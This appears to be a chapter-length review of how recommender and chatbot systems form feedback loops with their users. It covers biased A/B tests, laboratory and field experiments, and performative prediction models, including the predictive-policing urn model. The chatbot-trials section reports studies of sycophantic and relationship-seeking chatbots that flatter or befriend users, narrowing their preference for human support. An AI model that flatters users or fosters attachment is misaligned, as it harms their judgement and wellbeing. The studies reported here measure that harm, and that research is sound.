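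Ordinary tests sometimes produced very large errors, and one algorithm's rate appeared to be nearly ten times its true value. All three designs reduced the bias in the main comparison. Separating users and items worked best and clustering worst. The worked example ranked them the other way, but its assumption of 10% leakage was generous. The ranking also depended on the algorithms and on how distinct users' tastes were. In one comparison with very distinct tastes, separating users and items gave the most biased estimate of all. The other designs sometimes added a new bias in the opposite direction, but clustering didn't.

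They also looked for symbiosis bias on a real recommender with millions of users. In a 25% test, the company assigned whole countries to an algorithm that promoted recently published content. The control countries kept the old algorithm, so their viewing of new content should not have changed, but it rose more in those whose viewing overlapped heavily with that of treated countries. Among treated countries, overlap made almost no difference.

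We would expect this if the shared model learned from data in the treated countries which new content people liked, then recommended it elsewhere. But the company didn't randomly assign how much countries' viewing overlapped. Countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends, and people share videos across borders. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous evidence of how much the bias falls with better clusters. The test still shows why a company shouldn't assume that its control group is unaffected.

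A company can also keep only some of the other group's data. Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *BAFF* for automated auctions of advertising space, where an algorithm chooses an advert and a bid, and learns something only if the bid wins. When the new model trains, their filter discards the old model's records if the two models would have chosen very different adverts or if the old model bid much more than the new one would have.

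In their simulation, they trained a reference model on data it had collected without interference, then measured how far each alternative's choices differed from the reference model's. On their scale, the distance was 6.61 with fully shared data, 0.80 with separate data and 0.51 with the best filter, which kept only the 22% of the old model's records in which the new model would have chosen the same advert.

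A three-day live test was less conclusive. The advertiser paid an average of 19.58 per click in local currency with the reference model, 20.02 and 24.94 with the two filtered models, and 9.73 and 10.74 with the models trained on shared and separate data. The filtered models seem closer to the reference, but the confidence intervals are wide, running from 13.33 to 32.16 for the reference model and from 10.78 to 131.49 for one of the filtered models. The test covered one advertiser and one version of each model, so the differences may come from chance variation in training. Oh and colleagues recommend that companies try several filters on their own systems, which is sensible because the best filter differed between the simulation and the live test.

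### When a biased test still picks the better algorithm

A company choosing between two algorithms may not need the exact size of the effect, so a biased test is good enough if it picks the better algorithm. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, studied when biased tests do so, using multi-armed bandits, a standard model of learning by trial and error. At each step, an algorithm recommends one of several options and records how well it does. It has to balance exploring options with little data against exploiting the one that looks best so far.

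Their example is a website that recommends cleaning companies. Suppose a good company satisfies 80% of its customers and a bad one satisfies 20%. A greedy algorithm tries each company once, then always recommends the one with the better average. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the good company's first customer is unhappy and the bad company's first customer is happy. The good company then has an average of 0, and the bad company's average always stays above 0, so the algorithm recommends the bad company forever. Over 1,000 customers, this mistake alone reduces the number of satisfied customers by about 24 on average, and the loss keeps growing as more customers arrive.

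Now suppose the greedy algorithm shares data in an A/B test with one that occasionally tries each company at random. The exploring algorithm soon collects enough data to identify the good company, and the greedy one uses that data to switch to it. Li, Wang and Wang prove that the greedy algorithm's expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long the test runs. The exploring algorithm looks worse because it keeps losing customers to its experiments. The firm running the test therefore launches the greedy algorithm, which no longer gets the exploring algorithm's data.

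Li, Wang and Wang conclude that the test picks the better algorithm when the worse one explores too much. Such an algorithm keeps trying bad companies whatever data it receives, so it performs worse both in the test and alone. They also conclude that when the worse algorithm explores too little, shared data make the test pick the worse one.

They prove this for several simple families of algorithms, assuming that the companies' quality never changes and that customers always accept the recommendation. The incentive is probably similar in real recommenders, which are more complicated. A company that chooses every new version by an ordinary A/B test may gradually favour versions that explore less. Each version would look like an improvement, even though the shared data would become less informative.

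Companies usually don't know in advance which case they are in, but they often launch a new algorithm in stages, giving it to more and more users. Li, Wang and Wang base a warning rule on these staged launches. If the average outcome across all users falls as more of them get the algorithm that did better in the test, the test may have picked the wrong one. The earlier video service example illustrates this.

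| Share of users with the new algorithm | New group | Old group | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.34 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 25% | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 75% | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| 100% | 1.15 | – | 1.15 |

The new algorithm is ahead by 0.05 at every stage where there is a comparison. Zheng and Zhao suggest checking whether the estimated effect changes as the new algorithm reaches more users, but here that check would show no change, even though viewing across all users falls steadily from 1.29 to 1.15 hours.

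Under this rule, a seasonal rise in viewing could hide a real loss, because the stages happen at different times. The service could avoid this by running two stages at once, giving the new algorithm to 5% of users in some randomly chosen countries and 50% in others. Each country's recommendations would have to depend mainly on its own data, since otherwise both sets of countries would get recommendations based on the same mixture of data.

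## Experiments that follow people through repeated use

A trial on a live platform usually involves too few people to change what the shared model learns. In a laboratory, researchers can train a small model on participants' answers and show its outputs to other people, so they can measure each step of the loop. They can also follow volunteers through weeks of chatbot use, long enough for some habits to form.

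### A loop built in the laboratory

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad. People answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of 3.1 percentage points.

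The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets. It classified 65.3% of them as more sad, so its bias was about five times as large as people's.

The network probably amplified the bias because the answers were so inconsistent. Only 63% of them were correct, and when the faces don't reliably predict the answer, a model can improve its predictions by choosing the more common answer more often. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on two artificial batches of labels, each with 53% "more sad". The network's bias was 3 points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it classified every set of faces as more sad when the labels were random.

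In the last stage, 50 new people judged each set, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers measured bias from people's first answers, given before seeing the network's answer for that set. Any change in these first answers therefore came from what people had learned on earlier sets, not from copying. People answered "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first 50 sets, which is almost no bias, and 61.4% of the time in the last 50.

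For comparison, the researchers ran the same three stages with people in place of the network.

| Share of "more sad" answers | With the network | With people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people trained on those answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New people, before seeing any answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New people, while seeing the second stage's answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

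People didn't amplify the bias, and the new group didn't learn it from them. Participants' beliefs about the source also affected their answers. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, the share in the last 50 sets was 55.3% instead of 61.4%. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, it was 54.6%.

The human and AI conditions aren't fully comparable, because each new participant in the human condition saw answers from 50 people, six from each, while those in the AI condition saw answers from a single network. People might have picked up more bias from one consistently biased human partner than they did from this mixture.

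The experiment ran this loop once, from people to the network and then to new people. The researchers didn't retrain the network on the last group's answers. The abstract describes a "snowball effect", but the experiment shows only the first pass, in which a human bias of 3.1 points grew to 6.3.

The bias might or might not keep growing in a second turn. If a new network again multiplied the bias by five, its own bias would be about 31 points, and the next group's might reach 13. But if the new network's bias stayed near 15 points, the next group would end up at about 6 again, and the bias would stop growing. The new network's bias could stay that low if people who have worked with a network give more consistent answers, since a network amplifies bias less when its training data are less noisy. The bias may also fade between turns. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long it lasts, and people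 in the first group lost most of theirs with practice.

*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that AI can amplify biases over repeated feedback. The last group saw the network's answers hundreds of times, but the network did not learn from their answers.

Other experiments in the study tested only how people respond to an AI system. In one, 50 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, alongside an algorithm whose estimates were about 25 points too high. Their own estimates rose by an average of 5 points, and the bias grew by about 1 point with each of five blocks. When another 50 people worked with an accurate algorithm, their errors shrank by 3.6 points.

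### Passing stories along a chain

Researchers can run more passes without retraining a model by passing along what people and AI produce. In a chain experiment, each participant receives something an earlier participant made, changes it and passes it on.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) did this with stories, in networks of people, AI or both. Participants didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the stories they received. The researchers measured diversity by how much the stories differed in meaning.

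In the first five rounds, the AI-only networks had the most diverse stories. Their diversity then fell by 0.03, while diversity in the mixed networks rose by 0.10 over the experiment. By the final rounds, the mixed networks had the most diverse stories. A study that stopped after five rounds would have found the AI-only networks more diverse. The overall averages would also have hidden the change, since they were 0.88 for the AI-only networks and 0.86 for the mixed ones.

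A chain can also help locate the cause of a change. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) divides creating a story into planning, writing, reviewing and revising. In its second study, a person does one of these jobs and AI does the other three, so the study can compare the effect of human work at each stage. Neither design shows what would happen if a developer trained the next model on the finished stories.

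### Weeks with a chatbot

Three randomised trials have followed people through weeks of chatbot use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) compared text with a neutral voice and a more emotionally expressive one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its user. The researchers added or subtracted a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity, which let them set the strength precisely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) studied sycophancy, defined as actively affirming the user's views.

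| | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | 4 weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | 3 weeks, 12 sessions |
| What the researchers randomised | Text or voice, and type of topic | Five levels of friendliness, type of topic, and memory | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none |
| People enrolled | 2,539 | 2,028 | 1,400 |
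| Completed | 39% | 90% | 84% with a chatbot, 90% without |
| Memory between sessions | On | On for half | Off |

The trial of friendliness shows why a single session can mislead. After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. But people with the relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster over the month than with the other versions. They also became 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

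This looks like attachment growing while enjoyment fades, but people may also have been sad because they were about to lose access to the chatbot. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week. The questionnaire asked whether people were sad that their conversations had finished for the week, and by then the conversations had finished for good. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly giving some people a longer trial and comparing the groups in week four.

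Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that people normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic chatbot narrowed this preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, which is evidence that the effect persists but not that it builds up. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

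Participants did feel more understood by the chatbot from session to session, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. The researchers wiped the chat history after every conversation, so the change must have come from the people, who may have grown used to the chatbot or learned how to talk to it.

Kirk and colleagues found no effect of relationship-seeking on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects within a month. Sycophancy had no significant effect on how much time people spent with others, how well they felt others understood them, or their intellectual humility.

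An average can hide a few people who change a lot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report to Fang and colleagues' trial, also tracked heavy users of ChatGPT outside the trial. The share of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell for most of them, but rose for a small group. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking chatbot, one extra person comes to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder to part from it.

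### Comparisons that random assignment doesn't protect

By the end of the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every participant had a chatbot, so the time of year could equally have caused these changes. A comparison group without a chatbot would have helped to tell which was responsible.

Kirk and colleagues compared their participants with 1,506 people who had only one conversation and returned a month later. Those who had used the chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each study because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

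Fang and colleagues also report that people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. They didn't randomise how long people used it, and lonely people may chat more. They accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in week two could have become lonelier and also used the chatbot more.

Adjusting for usage time causes a less obvious problem in the comparison of text and voice. Fang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users after adjusting for time spent. But the type of chatbot affected usage time, which averaged 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the expressive voice. Among people who chatted for 6 minutes a day, the expressive-voice users were therefore typical of their group, while the text users were unusually keen. Comparing them undoes some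 of the balance created by random assignment. Researchers should first report the difference between the full groups, without adjusting for anything that happened after assignment.

The timing of the first measurement also matters. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence on the chatbot after a week of use. Their trial would have missed any effect that appeared in that week and then stayed level, because the effect would already have been part of the baseline.

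Dropout can create a difference between groups even when the treatment has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 people to each of two chatbots, and 200 in each group become lonely. In both groups, 40% of the other people finish the trial. Lonely people find the first chatbot comforting and the second cold, so 50% of them finish with the first and only 30% with the second. Among those who finish, about 24% of the first group and 16% of the second are lonely.

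| | Comforting chatbot | Cold chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people who finish | 100 | 60 |
| Other people who finish | 320 | 320 |
| Share of the group that finishes | 42% | 38% |
| Share of finishers who are lonely | 24% | 16% |

The comforting chatbot appears to make people lonely, although both groups had the same number of lonely people and nearly the same dropout rate. Similar dropout rates therefore don't prove that dropout is harmless. This is a serious concern for a trial in which 61% of participants didn't finish or didn't meet the rules for inclusion. Researchers can reduce the problem by paying people to complete the final survey even if they have stopped using the chatbot.

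The sycophancy trial had much less dropout, and Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between conditions. However, their reported test result matches a comparison of three groups, so it probably covers only the three chatbot groups and omits the group without a chatbot, which had less to do and a higher completion rate.

### Which part of the loop the trials ran

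None of these trials included retraining the model on participants' conversations. Each chatbot responded to its user within a conversation, and some also remembered earlier ones. The trials therefore measure how people respond to repeated use of much the same system, not the effects of repeated retraining.

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of memory by randomly giving half of their participants a chatbot that remembered previous conversations. People noticed the difference, but memory had little effect on most outcomes. The four-week study may have been too short for memory to matter, or the chatbot's summaries of past chats may be a weaker form of memory than what newer assistants store.

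In a separate study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Training on such choices might make the next model more sycophantic. This isn't certain, because the preference model that Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested barely changed the share of disempowering answers. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on one group's choices, give it to a new group, and repeat this several times.

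### Keeping some people on the old system

A company can look for slow effects with a long-running holdout, in which it launches a new system but keeps a small random group of users on the old one for months or years. If the video service keeps 1% of its users on the old ranking for a year, it can compare their viewing with everyone else's at any point, including after many rounds of retraining.

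The holdout group has to keep showing how people behave under the old system. People may leave the group by opening new accounts, and those who dislike the old ranking may leave the service. Engineers also have to keep the old ranking running and give the holdout group any unrelated improvements, such as a faster video player. Otherwise the comparison will measure the combined effect of a year of product changes, not just the effect of the new ranking.

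A shared model causes interference here too. In the earlier example of two algorithms that learn from the same data, launching the new one cut viewing from 1.30 to 1.15 hours a day. If the service kept 1% of users on the old algorithm as a holdout, that algorithm would learn almost entirely from the new one's data, and those users would watch only 1.10 hours. The launch would therefore seem to have added 0.05 hours. To correct this, the service would need to keep the two algorithms' training data separate, as in an A/B test, because running the holdout for longer would not help.

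### Returning both groups to the same system

Another approach is to run an ordinary trial and then give both groups the same system. If the groups still behave differently, the people who had the new system have probably learned something from it.

Suppose that after eight weeks, people with a new ranking watch 60 minutes of cooking videos a week and those with the old one watch 50. The service then gives everyone the old ranking. The next week, the first group watches 54 minutes and the second still watches 50. Of the original 10-minute difference, 4 minutes carried over and 6 depended on still having the new ranking.

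*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) used this method at Google to study whether people learn to ignore search adverts. The study found that people became more or less likely to click on adverts depending on the quality of the adverts they had already seen. Google used the results when it halved the amount of advertising in its mobile search.

They also describe a version that doesn't require ending the treatment. Each day, a fresh random group gets the new system for that day only, and the researchers compare it with a group that has had the system all along. Both groups see the same system that day, so a difference between them points to learning.

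These tests assume that only the people differ once everyone has the same system. A personalised recommender breaks this assumption because its rankings also depend on what each person watched during the trial. The extra 4 minutes could come from a new taste for cooking, or from the old ranking responding to eight weeks of cooking videos in people's histories. To tell these explanations apart, the service could show everyone the same unpersonalised list for a few days, or exclude the trial period's data from the ranking.

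The result also depends on when the researcher measures people's habits, because they can fade within days. Some habits, such as skipping the first result in a particular layout, may appear only when people use the system where they formed them. If both groups trained one shared model, the test can't detect the effect of what that model learned, because both groups get its recommendations.

A chatbot trial would need only one more week to add a return test. After three weeks with different chatbots, everyone would use the neutral one for a fourth. If the people who had used the sycophantic version still preferred AI advice more than the others did, the effect would have lasted after the flattery stopped.

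### Using early outcomes to predict later ones

Researchers often can't wait for the long-term outcome, so they measure a surrogate outcome, which is something they can observe sooner that predicts it. The video service might find in its records that each extra minute people watch per week in their first month goes with half a day more use in month six. If a new ranking adds 2 minutes per week in the first month, the service would predict one more day of use in month six.

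This prediction assumes that the new ranking affects later use only through those early minutes. Suppose the ranking adds 2 minutes by promoting videos with misleading titles. Viewers gradually lose trust in the service, which reduces use by 1.5 days by month six. The true effect is a loss of half a day, but the early minutes reflect only the gain. Asking viewers in the first month whether the videos were worth watching might reveal the problem, so several surrogates are usually safer than one.

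The prediction also requires the old relationship between early minutes and later use to hold under the new ranking, which it may not do even without misleading titles. Keen viewers watch more in the first month and also stay longer, so the records could show a strong link even if extra minutes do nothing to keep anyone on the service.

When chatbot developers train on people's immediate ratings, they use those ratings as a surrogate for later benefit. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, criticise the assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, first-session ratings of engagement overstated the advantage of relationship-seeking chatbots at session 20 by more than a factor of two, and did not indicate that people would become sadder to part from them.

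The best way to check a surrogate is to compare its predictions with the results of long experiments. Hohnhold and colleagues first ran experiments that measured people's learning directly, then built their model for predicting long-term effects from short-term measures. A surrogate that works for small changes to adverts may fail for a redesigned feed, so the checks should include changes similar to the one under study.

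### How many passes a study needs

In the straight-line model, a permanent change that adds 1 at the first pass has added (1 − bⁿ)/(1 − b) after n passes and adds 1/(1 − b) in the long run. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of the long-run effect that a study of n passes can see:

share seen = 1 − bⁿ

Four passes show 94% of the long-run effect (1 − 0.5⁴) when the feedback strength is 0.5, but only 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) when it is 0.9.

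| Feedback strength b | Seen after 1 pass | After 4 | After 12 | Passes needed to see 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | Over 99% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 59% | 93% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 34% | 72% | 22 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 19% | 46% | 45 |

At a feedback strength of 0.9, seeing 90% of the effect takes nearly two years if the service retrains monthly.

The calculation needs a value for b, which the researcher usually doesn't know in advance. One solution is to work backwards from the number of passes to a limit on b. Four passes show at least 90% of the long-run effect only if b is at most 0.56, and 12 passes only if b is at most 0.83. A researcher can report this limit with the result so readers know how strong the feedback would have to be for the study to miss more than 10% of the long-run effect.

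Another approach is to measure the effect twice and estimate the long-run effect from how quickly it is levelling off. Suppose the new ranking has added 2.95 minutes of viewing after four passes and 4.16 after eight. The second four passes added 1.21 minutes, which is 41% of what the first four added. If each further set of four adds 41% of the one before, the total approaches 2.95/(1 − 0.41), or 5 minutes. But small measurement errors can change this estimate a lot. If the true figure after eight passes were 10% lower or higher than measured, the long-run effect would be 4.0 or 6.6 minutes, respectively.

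All of this assumes that b stays the same from pass to pass. But people's responses can change within weeks, as the fading appeal of the relationship-seeking chatbots shows. If they do, the effect at the end of a study may be larger than the lasting effect.

The researcher also has to count passes through the loop whose effect they want to measure. The laboratory experiment with sad and happy faces completed one pass through retraining. If its loop followed the straight-line model, that pass would produce half of the long-run effect at a feedback strength of 0.5 and a tenth at 0.9. The chatbot trials lasted for weeks but included no retraining, so n is 0 for the retraining loop and the trials measured none of its long-run effect.

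## Equations for a system retrained on data it has influenced

Experiments seldom last through many rounds of retraining. Researchers can instead write equations for how a model changes people's behaviour and how data on that behaviour change the next model, then calculate where the cycle leads. The equation for cooking videos described this cycle for a single number. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) described it for models with any number of adjustable settings. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, as the video service's predictions do.

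### The distribution map

Let θ stand for a model's settings and z for one record, such as the minutes someone spent on a video. The distribution map, D, gives the data that each possible model would produce, so if the service uses model θ, its records follow the distribution D(θ). The loss, ℓ(z; θ), is the size of the model's error on a record. Retraining picks the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the last model produced:

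θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from D(θ(t))

In the cooking example, θ is the predicted number of minutes, and D(θ) is a distribution of viewing times with an average of 10 + 0.8θ. If the loss is squared error, the best prediction is the average, so retraining gives the same equation as before, x(t+1) = 10 + 0.8·x(t).

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model, as happens at 50 minutes. A model is optimal if no other has a lower average loss when each is tested on the data that it would itself produce. In symbols:

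θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ_stable)

θ_optimal = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θ)

In the first line the data stay the same while the candidate models vary. In the second, each candidate brings its own data.

The basic map has no memory. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that, under this map, people respond to each model as if it were the first one the developer had ever used. This wouldn't fit the users of X who kept following the accounts that the algorithm had shown them. Modeling lasting changes in people's preferences requires separate equations.

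### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by one unit, the records in one model's dataset would have to move by at most ε units on average to turn it into the other's. γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a large γ means that the data firmly determine the best model. β is the most the slope of the loss can change when a record or the model changes by one unit. The condition requires people's behaviour to respond weakly enough to the model, relative to how firmly the data determine the next one. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

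With squared error and a single prediction, γ and β are both 2. If each extra predicted minute shifts everyone's viewing by b minutes, ε is the absolute value of b, and the condition holds when b is between −1 and 1. This is the same limit on feedback strength as in the straight-line equation.

The condition is hard to check on a real platform because it has to hold for every pair of possible models. An experiment that moves search results down by one place measures how people respond to a small change to the present system, and they may respond much more strongly to a larger one. If the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it isn't guaranteed to.

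Cutoffs are a common reason that retraining fails to settle. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention that schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level, and that in Wisconsin the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. In an extreme version, based on an example by Perdomo and colleagues, every student with a prediction below 50% gets help and graduates, and no other student gets help or graduates. If the first model predicts 0% for everyone, they all graduate. The next model therefore predicts 100%, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates. The model after that predicts 0% again, and the cycle never ends, since no single prediction is stable.

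The predictions approach 50% if the school trains each model on all the data so far, rather than only the latest year's. They run 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on. Farina and Perdomo prove more generally that if a training method's average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, then choosing at random among the successive models it produces is nearly stable, however people respond to predictions. But when predictions have a strong influence, finding one stable model belongs to a class of problems thought to have no fast general solution.

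The school's eventual prediction of about 50% is off by about 50 percentage points for every student, because each one is certain either to graduate or not to. Retraining keeps this prediction only because no other fixed prediction does better on the same records.

### Why a stable outcome can be a bad one

Perdomo and colleagues also use the example of the bank whose high interest rates lead to more defaults. Suppose the bank charges a high rate to anyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and that in a group of similar applicants, 10% would default at the low rate and 30% at the high one.

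If the bank's first model predicts a risk of 15%, the group gets the low rate and 10% of them default. The next model predicts 10%, and so does every model after that. If the first model predicts 25%, the group gets the high rate, 30% default, and every later model predicts 30%. Both outcomes are stable, and in both cases the later predictions match the bank's records exactly. Three times as many borrowers default in the second case because the first prediction was 10 points higher.

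*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model. It also explains why stability is much easier to check than optimality. The bank can test for stability by retraining on its current records and seeing whether the model changes. To find out whether 10% would be better than 30%, it needs to know how people would behave under a model it isn't using. An auditor therefore can't infer from accurate, steady predictions that a system is harmless.

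Even an optimal model is optimal only for the loss the developer chose. Suppose a service predicts the chance that viewers will finish a certain kind of video. If it predicts 50%, 65% of viewers finish, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the share who finish by a quarter of a point, because the service promotes these videos more when its prediction is higher. This simplifies another example by Perdomo and colleagues.

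| Model | Prediction | Viewers who finish | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| Optimal | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |

The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, yet its average error is lower than the stable model's. It promotes the video more, which makes viewers more alike and their behaviour easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning what people would do under present conditions. When people respond only weakly to predictions, the stable and optimal models are close together, so steering gains little. Neither model accounts for whether finishing the video was worth anyone's time.

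### Police patrols as draws from an urn

In the examples so far, the model changes what people do, but a model can also change which events get recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) studies software that sends police to neighbourhoods based on past crime records, many of which come from the patrols themselves.

They used an urn model, a standard tool in probability. The urn starts with one ball for neighbourhood A and one for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball at random, so a neighbourhood's chance of getting the next patrol is its share of the balls. They patrol that ball's neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime there, they add another ball of the same kind.

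Suppose the two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime and every patrol finds some. On the first day, each has a 1/2 chance of getting the patrol. If it goes to A, the urn then holds two balls for A and one for B, so A has a 2/3 chance of getting the second patrol. After two days, A's share of the balls is 25%, 50% or 75%, with a 1/3 chance of each. Over many more days, the share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. How the police end up dividing their time therefore depends on early luck, but the records seem to justify it.

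The feedback strength here is exactly 1. A neighbourhood with two thirds of the patrols supplies two thirds of the new records, so the data doesn't move its share back towards the true split. A small real difference in crime is enough to make the loop run away. Ensign and colleagues show that if patrols find crime 10% of the time in neighbourhood A and 11% of the time in neighbourhood B, nearly all patrols eventually go to B.

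The correction discards some of the crimes that patrols find. The chance of discarding one equals the neighbourhood's current share of the balls, so each discovery counts less in places the police visit more often. The table shows two days of the example with equal crime, in which the first day adds a ball for A.

| | Balls before the patrol (A, B) | Chance of adding an A ball | Chance of adding a B ball |
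|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no correction | 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Day 2, no correction | 2, 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Day 1, corrected | 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Day 2, corrected | 2, 1 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

On the second day with the correction, A has a 2/3 chance of getting the patrol and then a 1/3 chance that the police keep the record, so the chance of both is 2/9. For B the chances are 1/3 and 2/3, which also give 2/9. A's early lead no longer brings it more balls than B. In the 10% and 11% case, new balls for A and B arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 whatever their current shares, and B settles at 52% of the patrols instead of nearly all. The correction also worked in a simulation based on Oakland drug crime records.

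Reports from residents don't depend on where the police go, so they act as an outside signal. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the runaway effect but can't remove it without the correction. For example, if residents also report a crime on 1% of days in A and 1.1% of days in B, B's share of patrols settles at about 63% without the correction.

The corrected urn estimates how often patrols find crime, which may differ from how often crime happens. If officers search people more readily in B, that bias remains in the data. The model also assumes that patrols don't deter crime. A video service could make a similar correction by giving more weight to views of videos that it rarely shows, but only if it has recorded how likely it was to show each one.

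### Strong influence and a stable signal

A recommender may influence what people watch far more than the videos' quality does. Predictions can then grow without limit, and the convergence condition fails. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can still recover something useful in this case.

Hardt's example is also a service that predicts watch time. Let s be the stable signal for a video, meaning the part of its watch time that doesn't depend on the prediction, and let f be the prediction. Average watch time is then s + b·f, where b is the feedback strength. The service trains its model with regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large predictions. It minimises the squared error plus δ times the squared prediction, where δ is a number the service chooses. Each retraining then gives

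f(t+1) = (s + b·f(t)) / (1 + δ)

Developers normally use such a penalty to keep a model from fitting noise in its data. Here it also reduces the effective feedback strength from b to b/(1 + δ). For any feedback strength, a large enough δ makes the predictions settle at s/(1 + δ − b). If b is the same for every video, each prediction is the same multiple of the video's signal, so the predictions rank the videos in the right order. This is what Hardt means by converging to the direction of the signal.

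Suppose the signal is 10 minutes for cooking and 5 for football, and b is 1.5. The first model wrongly predicts 0 minutes for cooking and 20 for football.

| Predicted minutes | First model | After 1 pass | After 2 | After 4 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, δ = 1 | 0 | 5 | 8.8 | 13.7 | 18.9 | 20 |
| Football, δ = 1 | 20 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10 |
| Cooking, no penalty | 0 | 10 | 25 | 81 | 1,133 | none |
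| Football, no penalty | 20 | 35 | 58 | 142 | 1,720 | none |

With the penalty, cooking overtakes football at the fourth pass, and its prediction ends up twice football's, matching the ratio of their signals. Without the penalty, football stays ahead, and retraining never corrects the first model's mistake.

The service has learned which videos have the stronger signal, but it still has a large influence on how much people watch. In the long run it predicts 20 minutes of cooking, and people watch 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 minutes, four times the signal of 10. The signal includes anything that brings people to a video regardless of the prediction, including habit, so it doesn't necessarily measure quality.

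Hardt also analyses a second method, in which the service rescales all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. This works for positive feedback of any strength, from almost any starting point, but it can be slow. If 90% of the influence on clicks comes from the ranking and 10% from quality, each retraining is guaranteed to remove only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% of the initial error could take 22 retrainings, or nearly two years at one a month.

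The result about direction depends heavily on feedback being equally strong for every video. Suppose b is 1.5 for football but only 0.5 for cooking, perhaps because football clips play automatically. With δ = 1, cooking settles at 10/(2 − 0.5) = 6.7 minutes and football at 5/(2 − 1.5) = 10 minutes. The order is now wrong, and further retraining won't correct it. Hardt gives the formula for this case too. Platforms promote different items in different ways, so I expect uneven feedback to be normal.

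### Feedback strength from three successive models

The same equation offers a way to estimate feedback strength without an experiment. When a researcher subtracts one retraining from the next, the signal cancels out:

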